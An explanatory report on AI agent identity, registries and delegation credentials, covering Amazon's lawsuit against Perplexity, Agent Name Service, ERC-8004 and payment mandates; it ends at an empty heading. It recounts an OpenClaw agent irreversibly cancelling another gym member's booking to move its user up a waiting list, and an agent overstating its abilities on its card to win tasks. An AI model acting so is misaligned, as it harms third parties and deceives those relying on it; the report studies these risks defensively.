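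Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents about a year before the lawsuit. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon had warned before the release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to give Comet's assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon alleges that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

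Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and under a similar California law.

Amazon argues that an outside service that buys things for customers should identify itself and accept a store's decision not to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which restaurants can turn down. Perplexity responds that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, anyone who may shop at a store may use an agent to do it, and the store has no more say over the agent than over the customer's choice of browser.

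Perplexity also says Amazon is protecting its advertising. It told the court that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for the ads Amazon shows its customers. Amazon earned roughly $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025 and has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. The motive is plausible, but a shop can be entitled to make a rule even if its reason is selfish. Amazon also complained that it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's disguised traffic.

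In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order within days.

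On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. A company that sues under the CFAA has to prove, among other things, that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on the first element. The court took "access" to mean entering the computer system, and held that the customer had done this with the assistant's help. The assistant was "a tool, not a person", so Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents.

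The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla had supported Perplexity in a joint brief, and the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had asked the court to read the law narrowly. The court did so, but it also limited its decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in some other way. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The decision therefore doesn't establish that a user's agent may go wherever the user may go.

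Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, sees two problems with the reasoning. If a software company does enough of the work, a court may treat it as the one entering the site, but nobody knows how much is enough. And if the user is the one entering, a site that objects may take action against the user.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.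 The accusation could matter a good deal because the August ruling depended on the finding that it was customers who entered Amazon's site, through their own computers.

### Amazon's terms and Meta's Muse

Amazon could block the agents it detected without first winning in court. On 20 September it blocked Muse, a personal agent Meta had released earlier that month, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent's access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". This wording treats the access as a breach of the customer's contract with Amazon, an approach the Ninth Circuit's footnote had left open.

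Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a piece of text in their web requests, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*. Amazon says Muse doesn't do this, appears to capture customers' login details, and can read their purchase histories. Meta said at Muse's launch that login details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

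The court's reasoning would also be harder to apply to Muse. Comet runs on the customer's computer, while each copy of Muse runs in a separate virtual machine within Meta's infrastructure, so a judge could more easily find that Meta itself was accessing Amazon's site.

Even if Muse had identified itself, Amazon might have blocked it before long. Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT, and also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). An operator that follows Amazon's rule on identification makes its agent easier to block and gets no promise of admission. Perplexity faced the same choice before it released Comet, and chose to make Comet look like Chrome.

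## Registries of agents

A hotel that wants to know who runs an unfamiliar agent can look in Cloudflare's directory, but it lists the agent only if the operator applied. A shared registry would let any site look up any registered agent. Its designers have to decide what each entry represents, who vouches for it and how to detect false entries.

### IDs for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares its proposed IDs to aircraft tail numbers, which identify individual planes and let people look up their maintenance and accident records. An AI ID would identify one instance, such as a single chat session, so the hotel could bar an abusive customer's instance of the travel assistant and still admit Ana's.

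Each ID has an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are facts about the instance or links to those facts. The paper tentatively suggests three attributes: a description of the system and its test results, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. Some attributes could be visible only to certain readers. For example, a website might see the operator's name, while only the authorities could see the user's.

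The operator would issue the IDs, since it starts each instance and knows whom it serves. It would sign them so that nobody else could forge them. It would also need to link each ID to the agent's messages, or a stranger could copy a genuine ID and attach it to another agent. The hotel would still have to trust the operator, and the paper leaves open when it should.

An ID would be most useful when one agent causes trouble in several places. Suppose an agent malfunctions and starts spamming a dozen forums. Each forum can block it, but it can move on to others. If the forums all see the same ID, they can report the same agent to its operator, who can shut it down.

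Chan and colleagues concede several limits. People who run agents on their own computers have no operator to issue an ID, so a strict requirement would shut them out or push them towards a company's service. Users can lend their IDs to others. The attributes can be out of date, as when OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its published description of the system. If someone fakes an ID, an innocent user may be blamed, and a long-lasting ID could let companies track a user much as cookies do. The paper therefore recommends trying IDs first where agents move money or contact people, and slowing down agents without IDs instead of refusing them.

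### What counts as one agent

Suppose Ana's assistant starts three sub-agents to compare flights, trains and hotels, and closes them a minute later. This could count as one agent (the start-up's product), four (Ana's copy and its sub-agents) or thousands (every customer's copy). If the start-up changes the underlying model overnight, Ana still sees the same name and chat history, but the agent's past behaviour is now a poorer guide to what it will do next.

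Chan and colleagues suggest rules for when an agent's ID should change. A saved conversation would keep its ID when the user reopens it, because the old messages still affect what the agent does. If a user splits a conversation into two and continues both, each branch would get a new ID that links back to the original. A merged instance would get a new ID that links to the instances it was made from. Extra training would change the part of the ID that names the system.

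The links would help investigate a scammer who tells one agent to create many others, each of which makes fraudulent phone calls through a different operator. An investigator with the ID of one calling agent could follow the links back to the first agent and its user. But a user can avoid creating the links, for instance by copying an old conversation into a new instance by hand.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about infrastructure for agents, want IDs to work for agents that exist "for 20 milliseconds or 20 years". A public entry for every instance seems impractical for the shortest-lived agents. Agent Name Service, one of the registries described below, aims to activate a typical registration within two minutes and to handle 1,000 an hour. If the start-up had 10,000 customers and each customer's assistant started three helpers, registering all 40,000 instances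 at that rate would take 40 hours.

Most designs therefore register something that lasts longer, and this limits what they can record. An entry for a company can list whom to contact or sue, but can include very little about how a particular agent behaves. An entry for one version of the software can include the results of a safety test, but those results stop applying when the operator updates the software. Only an entry for an instance can record that this copy, working for this user, booked forty rooms. With the other kinds of entry, the hotel has to ask the operator for that information.

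The table compares the proposed IDs with four other designs. The signature agent card is a file in which the sender of signed web requests describes itself. Agent Name Service relies on domain names, ERC-8004 is a blockchain registry, and the legal entity identifier (LEI) is an existing code for organisations.

| Design | One entry stands for | Who vouches for it | Who can read it | How a false entry comes to light |
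|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI IDs | One running instance | The operator | Those who deal with the agent, with some details restricted | Audits of the operator's information |
| Signature agent card | One sender of signed requests | The sender | Anyone, unless the registry is private | Sites check signatures and watch behaviour |
| Agent Name Service | One version of an agent at one domain | A registration authority, which checks control of the domain | Anyone, in the public version | Monitors compare live records with a public log |
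| ERC-8004 | One token on one blockchain | Nobody | Anyone | Other users' ratings |
| LEI | One organisation | An accredited issuer | Anyone | Checks against business records |

### The signature agent card

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, specifies a signature agent card to help sites that don't recognise a signer's domain. The card can give a name, contact addresses and the location of the sender's public keys. It can also state whether a user triggers the visits, what the sender does with the pages, how many requests to expect and which robots.txt rules the software follows.

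A registry in this design is a text file listing the addresses of such cards. Anyone can keep one, for example on GitHub, and require a login to read it. The hotel might use a list from its trade association instead of Cloudflare's. Registry keepers can also notify sites when they add or remove an entry.

Nearly every field is optional, so an operator can publish a valid card without a contact address. The draft also offers little protection against false claims. It warns that malicious people may enter details that aren't theirs and tells sites to check any signatures. Checking signatures helps against forged cards, but a scraper's operator can still sign a card saying the scraper will obey robots.txt. The hotel would have to compare that claim with its server logs.

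Similar cards already exist in A2A, a protocol that lets agents give each other tasks. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave showing that a malicious agent could exaggerate its abilities on its card and win most of the tasks. The agent didn't have to defeat any identity check, because it wasn't pretending to be another agent.

### One registration in Agent Name Service

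Agent Name Service (ANS) adds an outside party that checks one fact before an entry is created. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. Courtney works at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and already advertises ANS registration.

Suppose the start-up wants to register its assistant at assistant.travel.example.

1. The start-up's software generates the agent's keys and sends a request to a registration authority. The request must include the domain name, a version number, a display name, at least one address where others can reach the agent, and a public key.
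2. The authority checks that the start-up controls the domain. It supplies a random value, and the start-up proves its control by publishing that value on its website or in its DNS records.
3. The authority obtains two certificates, which are signed statements that connect a key to a name. The server certificate is the ordinary kind that browsers check, and it covers the domain. The identity certificate covers the agent's full name, ans://v1.0.0.assistant.travel.example, which includes the version.
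4. The authority signs a record of the registration and adds it to a public log. Nobody can edit the record after this step. If something changes, the authority has to add a new one.
5. The start-up installs the certificates and adds some DNS records that the authority has written for it. One of them gives the address of the log entry.

The start-up has to repeat this whenever it changes the agent's code, even to fix a single line. ANS supplies software that reduces the work to one command.

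### One lookup in Agent Name Service

The assistant now contacts the hotel's booking system, which wants to know whose agent it is.

1. The assistant presents its identity certificate as the encrypted connection opens, and proves that it holds the matching secret key. The hotel's server checks who issued the certificate and reads the agent's name and version from it.
2. The server looks up _ans-badge.assistant.travel.example in the DNS. It picks the record for version 1.0.0, which contains the address of the log entry, and checks the signatures that protect the record from tampering.
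3. It downloads the entry and checks the registration authority's signature.
4. It checks that the entry really is in the log.
5. It checks that the latest entry still lists the agent as active, since the authority may have revoked the registration.

The fourth step depends on fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data change. The log's software calculates one for each entry, then combines them in pairs repeatedly until one fingerprint remains, which it signs. To show that an entry is in the log, the software sends the hotel only the fingerprints needed to repeat the calculation from that entry to the final fingerprint. A log with *n* entries requires about log₂ *n* of them, or about 30 for a billion entries. If somebody altered an old entry, the final fingerprint would no longer match the signed one.

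A hotel that wants a quick check can verify only an agent's ordinary certificate. Courtney and colleagues call this level Bronze, and they call it Gold when the agent also passes checks of its DNS records and log entry. The level describes how thoroughly the hotel checked, so the same agent can be Bronze at one hotel and Gold at another. If the hotel's server is behind a reverse proxy, the proxy has to check the certificate.

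### What an ANS entry leaves open

A successful lookup shows that whoever controls travel.example registered version 1.0.0 of an agent there, but not that the assistant is still running that version. The start-up could change the model without registering the change, and Courtney and colleagues leave technical proof of what is running to future work. The entry also covers every customer's copy of that version.

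The lookup doesn't show who is behind the domain either. The draft opens with the example of a fake supplier that uses a look-alike domain and a valid certificate to collect a $50,000 payment. This impostor controls the domain, so it could probably register it in ANS. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), also required the registration authority to validate the legal entity behind the agent. The second version made checks of the organisation optional, which makes registration easier for both honest hobbyists and impostors. It relies on separate rating services to reward operators who choose to be checked.

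ANS is better at catching entries that go wrong later. Monitors compare an agent's live DNS records with the log and publish any mismatch, such as a record that now points to a different website. Before acting, the authority must have reports from more than one monitor and repeat the check itself. It can then suppress the entry, and restore it if the reports turn out to be wrong. These checks won't catch the fake supplier, because its records would match the log.

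If one company runs both the registration authority and the log, an attacker who takes over that company can forge entries. The draft suggests regularly publishing the log's final fingerprint on an independent ledger. That would expose attempts to rewrite old entries, but it wouldn't stop the attacker from adding new false ones.

The Agent Name Service project now operates under the Linux Foundation. Its *Verifiable identity for AI agents* still describes the specifications as drafts and says that applications must decide what a verified agent may do.

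### DNSid and the legal entity identifier

Domain names can change owners. If the start-up fails and a spammer buys travel.example, sites might treat the spammer's agent as the one they used to trust. To prevent this, ANS checks control of the domain again at each renewal and revokes the old registration if the owner has changed.

DNSid, a rival proposal, would give an agent a lasting identity tied to a domain name. According to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, it aims to keep the responsible party traceable even if the agent changes keys or the domain changes owner. Innovation Labs, part of the domain registry company Identity Digital, submitted the proposal to the IETF in April 2026. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols,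 joined the group's advisory council in July.

Domain Brief describes several other proposals for recording agents in the DNS, including one from Verisign. The IETF held a special session on the subject in July but had not yet formed a working group. GoDaddy, Identity Digital and Verisign earn money from domain names, so they have a commercial interest in agents depending on the DNS. Using the DNS also makes technical sense because every website already uses it, and an operator with a website needs no new kind of account.

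An LEI is a 20-character code that identifies the organisation itself. Banks and other firms already use LEIs in financial transactions, and anyone can look one up in a public database. ANS lets operators include an LEI in a registration. If the start-up gave the same LEI for agents on five domains, a rating service could combine their records, and the start-up couldn't escape a bad reputation by moving to a sixth domain under that LEI.

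Since LEIs are public, an impostor could copy the start-up's. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a signed credential that lets an organisation prove that an LEI belongs to it. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees LEIs, published a paper on using vLEIs for payments by agents, according to *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026). A vLEI could have exposed the fake supplier, provided the paying agent knew which organisation it meant to pay. vLEIs would be much less useful for agents that hobbyists run at home, because LEIs are for organisations and businesses.

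### Registration without a gatekeeper

ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Anyone can pay a small fee to create an entry and receive a numbered token, which they can sell or give away. The token can point to a file with a description of the agent and its contact details. A second registry holds ratings from people or agents that have dealt with the agent. The standard also includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong, Li and colleagues found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) that it had not launched by May 2026.

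Entries need no approval, so no company can keep a competitor out, but this also means that nobody checks them before they appear. The specification from Ethereum makes the field for trust methods optional, and an entry without it only helps others find the agent.

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) also work without a central issuer. An agent's controller creates a pair of keys and an identifier, and publishes a document that connects the identifier to the public key. Other parties can issue signed credentials about the agent, such as a statement of what it can do. To check a credential, a site sends the agent a new random number, and the agent signs it together with the credential so nobody can reuse the answer.

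Xu and colleagues point out that a credential describes an agent as it was on the day of issue, and that the agent's workload, instructions and abilities may have changed since. Their system, AgentDID, therefore also requires evidence of the agent's current state. In trials on an Ethereum test network, it took seconds and cost less than a dollar. But it relies on the controller to set up the identity honestly, so it protects against impostors much better than against a dishonest controller.

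### What the ERC-8004 registry contains

Researchers can read the whole of ERC-8004 and have counted its entries several times. Xiong and colleagues found 173,473 on the three busiest blockchains by 13 May 2026. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 on 26 blockchains on 3 August. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) gives 530,266 on 16 blockchains for 1 September. The data service growthepie reports 1,172,447.

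These figures probably reflect real growth, but they don't measure it reliably. The August count has fewer entries on Ethereum than the May count (29,172 against 32,343), so the researchers can't have counted in the same way. The totals also count some agents more than once. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* gives the example of its author's own agent, which is registered on three blockchains and has a separate number and reputation on each.

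Most entries don't lead to a usable agent. In the May audit, 53% of entries on Ethereum, 37% on Base and 9% on BNB Smart Chain had no link to a descriptive file. Only 3% on Ethereum, 15% on Base and 4% on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file that listed at least one service, or about 7% of entries across the three chains. The audit counted any service that a file declared, although the paper's abstract calls these services "live", so the share that works may be lower. According to growthepie, about 7.5% of entries had a valid link. ASPERN, a company that tracks investment by agents, puts the share with a readable description at 22%. It also tried to contact 2,579 computers hosting agents, and 683 answered.

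Many entries are near copies. Xiong and colleagues found usable descriptions for 98,702 agents, but only 14,530 of the descriptions were distinct, and the 50 most common covered 77% of these agents. On Ethereum, nearly half of all entries came from transactions that registered several agents at once, up to 182 at a time. Some of this is innocent. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 entries and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses, so it was apparently registering agents for other people.

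An earlier analysis of about 34,000 agents, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that 95% had no recorded client; people were registering agents far faster than anyone was using them.

The ratings are also unreliable. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, 74% on Ethereum and 91% on Base as likely Sybil accounts, which a few people use to pose as many. On Base, 87% of rated agents had no ratings left after the researchers removed those from flagged reviewers. An agent's owner can't rate it directly but can do so from another account. Submitting a rating typically cost between 0.27 and 5.5 US cents, depending on the blockchain.

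A single rating can ruin an agent's score, because the standard doesn't require ratings to stay between 0 and 100 and its basic score is a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* changes the average to *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Under the specification, users should count only ratings from reviewers they trust, but no working system yet identifies those reviewers.

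### Would the worst operators register?

Scammers have no reason to volunteer for a registry that makes scams easier to trace. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that important services could require IDs. A telephone company, for example, could refuse to connect agents without one. Reddit did something similar when it made registration a condition of access. Such a requirement also gives bad operators a reason to register, ideally for them under someone else's name.

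If a registry's checks are weak, the members it certifies can be less trustworthy than those it doesn't, as happened with website seals. TRUSTe sold seals to websites that promised to respect visitors' privacy. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, compared certified sites with an independent database of unsafe ones. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites that visitors would otherwise distrust gain the most from a seal, and TRUSTe did too little to turn them away. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of skipping its promised annual checks in more than 1,000 cases.

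Code-signing certificates involve stronger checks. A software maker uses one to sign its programs, and Windows and antivirus software tend to trust signed programs more. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017) found that some attackers had signed malicious programs with keys stolen from honest companies. Others had obtained certificates by posing as real companies that didn't make software and so had no certificate. An investigator who traced such a signature would find the company that had been robbed or impersonated.

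The same could happen with agents. A registry that checks only that an applicant controls a domain will admit a scammer who buys one, while a registry that checks companies gives scammers a reason to impersonate a company or steal its keys. Checking companies is still worthwhile where a lot of money is at stake, because impersonating a company takes more effort than buying a domain, and scammers have to do it again each time they are caught. For an agent that only reads web pages, this check would mostly burden hobbyists.

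Some stricter proposals would have the state run the registry and make registrants liable for harm, or would limit how many identities one person can hold. Hadfield and colleagues prefer to start with voluntary adoption by companies. Their registry would give each agent an identifier that works like a licence plate. A hotel could see that a responsible person exists without learning who it is, and could ask the registry to trace that person if the agent caused harm. This would help only if the registry had properly checked the person's identity.

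## Proof of who sent an agent and what it may do

The hotel can learn from a registry that the start-up runs the assistant, but not that Ana sent it or set a limit of 300 euros. A delegation credential can show both. It is a signed grant that identifies the user (by name or pseudonym) and the agent, and states what the agent may do, within what limits and until when.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design for credentials meant to let a website check that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what it is trying to do.

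### How the design extends OAuth

The design starts from OAuth, the standard that Wikipedia recommends for bots that edit through other people's accounts. Suppose someone wants an online calendar to show her flight times. The calendar service sends her to the airline's site, where she logs in and approves the access. The service then receives an access token, a code that lets it read her itinerary but not cancel her flight. The token keeps working when she is offline.

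OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, lets people log in to one site with an account they hold at another, such as Google. The company that holds the account, called the OpenID provider, issues a signed ID token with information about the person.

South and colleagues keep this token and add two more:

- The **user's ID token** tells the hotel about Ana, just as it would if she logged in herself.
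- The **agent-ID token** identifies the assistant. It can also describe what the assistant can and can't do, and how it relates to other AI systems.
- The **delegation token** is Ana's grant. She signs it herself, and it contains the limits, an expiry time and, if she likes, a summary of the goal. It can also give an address where the hotel can check whether she has cancelled it.

Ana would log in to her provider, register the assistant there and sign the delegation token. The start-up could handle the registration in the background when she first opens the assistant. The delegation token includes fingerprints of the other two tokens, so a thief can't attach Ana's grant to a different agent.

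The main advantage of using OAuth is that websites already support it and have well-tested software for renewing and cancelling tokens. But Ana might have to sign in again for every site her agent uses, and her provider could see where her agents go. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative. Ana would hold these herself and show each site only the parts it needs, but programmers would have to rebuild much of what OAuth software already does.

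### From Ana's words to limits a hotel can check

Suppose Ana asks her agent to book two nights in Porto, somewhere quiet near the station, for under 300 euros. The hotel's software can check the price, but not whether the place is quiet. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce by itself, and structured rules too rigid for open-ended tasks. They propose that a language model translate the request into structured rules, which Ana reviews and ordinary software then enforces. Anything that doesn't fit into a rule remains guidance for the agent.

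They would base the rules mainly on the resources an agent can use, such as accounts, files and websites, because these are easier to list than every task the agent might attempt. An agent with no access to Ana's savings account can't spend from it, even if a scammer convinces it to try.

The review is a weak point because Ana might not notice if the model writes "300 euros a night" where she meant 300 in total. The agent could instead ask her to approve each risky step as it comes up, but people who get many such requests tend to start approving them without reading them, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue".

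### One booking, link by link

Suppose the assistant compares hotels, settles on hotel.example and hands the booking itself to a sub-agent. The assistant can only pass on authority that Ana gave it. As Otsuka and colleagues put the rule, each hand-over must narrow the set of permitted actions and never widen it. With invented values, the chain could look like this:

| | Ana's grant to the assistant | The assistant's grant to the sub-agent | The sub-agent's request |
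|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Search for and book a hotel | Book a room | Book a room |
| Place | Any hotel in Porto | hotel.example | hotel.example |
| Stay | One room, two nights in December | One room, 12–14 December | One room, 12–14 December |
| Total price | Up to €300 | Up to €280 | €264 |
| Time | Valid until 8 December | Valid until 12:15 on 1 December | Sent at 12:04 on 1 December |

The hotel receives both grants along with the request and makes five checks.

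1. Ana's key signed the first grant, and her provider vouches for her ID token.
2. The first grant names the assistant, and the assistant's key signed the second grant.
3. The second grant names the sub-agent, and the sub-agent's key signed the request.
4. Both grants are still valid.
5. The second grant stays within the first, and the request stays within the second.

In the last check, the hotel confirms that *r* ∈ *S* ⊆ *A*, where *A* is the set of actions Ana allowed, *S* is the set the assistant passed on, and *r* is the request. If the sub-agent malfunctions and asks for forty rooms, the hotel refuses because *r* is outside *S*. If the assistant writes a grant for 900 euros, the hotel refuses because *S* is not a subset of *A*, even though the grant's signature is valid.

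These checks don't limit total spending. The assistant could give two sub-agents 280 euros each, and each could book a room at a different hotel. Both grants fit within Ana's, and neither hotel knows about the other booking, so Ana could owe up to 560 euros. A payment card with a 300-euro cap would prevent this because the issuer sees both charges. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found two main gaps: limits on what agents can accumulate over many steps, and enforcement at the moment an agent acts.

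Most hotels couldn't carry out the five checks today. South and colleagues specify the token that Ana signs, but they describe the hand-over between agents more loosely. In their design, the second agent replies with its own structured interpretation of the limits, which the user or the first agent approves. The second agent can later provide a receipt for what it did. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles one hand-over well, but nobody has deployed a standard for verifying longer chains.

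*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes an extension that would represent and validate delegation chains. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) cites separate IETF drafts on agents that act for users and on chaining identities.

### What the record proves afterwards

If the hotel keeps the two grants and the signed request, it can show that Ana's key approved a booking of this kind and that this sub-agent made it. These records are much stronger evidence than a signed web request, which identifies only the start-up. If Ana says the assistant was only supposed to search, the hotel can produce her grant. If the hotel charged 900 euros, Ana can use the same grant to show that the hotel should have refused the booking.

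The record is less useful if Ana complains that the room faced a nightclub, because "quiet" never became a rule. It also can't show whether she read the grant before signing it, or whether somebody else had her phone.

The start-up's logs may explain why the assistant chose this hotel, but the start-up could alter them. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes linking an agent's records to expose such changes. Each signed record would identify the agent, its owner, the request and the decision that authorised the action. It would also contain a fingerprint of the agent's previous record, so a missing or altered record would break the chain. An unbroken chain wouldn't prove that the records were true when the software wrote them. The proposal is an individual submission to the IETF that expired in November 2026.

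### The payment companies' versions

Card companies have gone further than most websites in applying these ideas. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to Visa (2025), approved agents use the protocol to send merchants information, so that merchants can tell these agents from malicious bots and still see which customer is behind the purchase. Visa also keeps a directory of agents for merchants.

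Mastercard lets only registered agents pay through its Agent Pay service. In March 2026 it also published Verifiable Intent, a format developed with Google for recording what a shopper authorised. *Legal Context Protocol* describes its three layers:

- The card issuer signs a credential that links the shopper to a card. It lasts about a year.
- The shopper signs the limits, such as a maximum amount and the kinds of merchant allowed. This layer lasts about 15 minutes if the shopper is present, or between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent will buy by itself.
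- An agent that buys by itself signs a record of what it did, which lasts about five minutes.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses similar signed statements called mandates. In the original version, a shopper present at checkout signs a mandate for the exact basket, and a shopper who will be away signs one in advance that sets the conditions. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards, says Verifiable Intent is compatible with AP2. Verifiable Intent also shows each party only the data it needs.

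Visa's protocol therefore mostly helps a merchant recognise the agent, while the other two focus on what the shopper allowed. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, welcomes the card companies' schemes but points out that registration with a card network isn't portable, legally recognised proof of whom an agent represents or what that person authorised. Such registration doesn't help a hotel that takes payment by bank transfer.

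The limits also cover less than a shopper might expect. Under the *Verifiable Intent* specification, software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only for information. If Ana asks for a blue suitcase under 100 euros and her agent buys a red one for 95, the payment can pass every check. The specification leaves it to others to resolve disputes.

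In any case, the bank may not know what Ana asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, since a bank may see only what the agent spent. EMVCo, which sets chip card standards, is working on a shared service where merchants, banks and card networks could look up the shopper's authorisation before, during and after a payment, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

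European law may limit how far a mandate can replace the shopper's own confirmation. Banks in the EU generally have to use strong authentication when customers pay online, such as a fingerprint on a phone. Payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription renewal, are exempt. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, explains that under the EU Council's position on the new payment rules, a purchase that an agent makes at the customer's request can't use this exemption. Payments under a standing agreement between the customer and the merchant still could. Ana might therefore have to confirm the booking on her phone even though she has signed a mandate for it.

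Few purchases use any of this yet. In July 2026 Visa said it had worked with more than 30 European card issuers on live purchases by agents, at merchants including the travel site lastminute.com. According to Mastercard's *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce*, the company has enabled all its European issuers for such purchases, but banks have publicly completed only controlled purchases on Mastercard's own Priceless.com.

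Hobart-Williams (2026) reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October and expected to double that number within months. Visa didn't disclose how many of its 281 billion annual transactions came from agents, and its chief executive called the business "very small". In July Mastercard cited an estimate that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, or 0.2% by value. The share of purchases with a signed mandate is probably even lower.

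Those figures may already be out of date because the July estimate came before Meta released Muse in September. According to Birch, Meta reported that 10 million people in the United States had downloaded Muse within 40 days, that shopping was its most common use, and that the average purchase was over $200. Amazon's block on Muse shows that an agent can become popular with shoppers without a merchant's consent.

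### Three checks, and what to do without a credential

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, applies the same ideas to public services and ordinary businesses. It recommends three checks on every request with serious consequences.

1. Who sent this? The service checks the operator's signature and turns away agents that don't have one.
2. What did the person allow? The service checks that the permission covers this exact action and that it hasn't expired or been cancelled.
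3. What are the service's own limits? These include spending caps, a list of allowed actions, and a fresh "are you sure?" to the person before anything unusual or irreversible.

If the request passes, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt, so they can see and challenge what the agent did. If the request fails, the service refuses it and gives a reason.

The first two checks work only if the service knows it is dealing with an agent, and an agent working inside Ana's own browser can look exactly like her. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, not that a human is clicking. The service still needs to limit the action itself, whoever seems to be requesting it.

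The hotel could cap online bookings at five rooms, ask the guest to confirm anything unusual and allow free cancellation for a day. These measures would stop the forty-room booking without the hotel having to detect an agent, though they would also inconvenience someone planning a wedding. The confirmation request has to reach Ana in a way that her agent can't answer for her. If the agent reads her email, it could click a confirmation link there, so a prompt that needs her fingerprint would be safer.

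Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI governance software, describes a case in which a service failed to limit what an agent could do. An Australian man asked an OpenClaw agent to book a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list, so he asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that it could cancel other members' reservations through the booking system. It cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list, and nobody could undo this. A credential would have correctly shown that the agent worked for a real member, but the gym also needed to check whether that member was allowed to cancel other people's reservations.

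Loosemore sees the payment schemes as evidence that checks on permission can work, but doesn't know whether the approach will carry over to benefits, health or housing. It is much easier to write down permission to spend up to 300 euros than to write down what an agent may say in a benefits application. Liivak (2026), in *The infrastructure that makes agent-compatible public services possible*, gives the example of an agent that has a valid mandate but applies for a benefit its user isn't entitled to.

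### When an agent with a valid credential does the wrong thing

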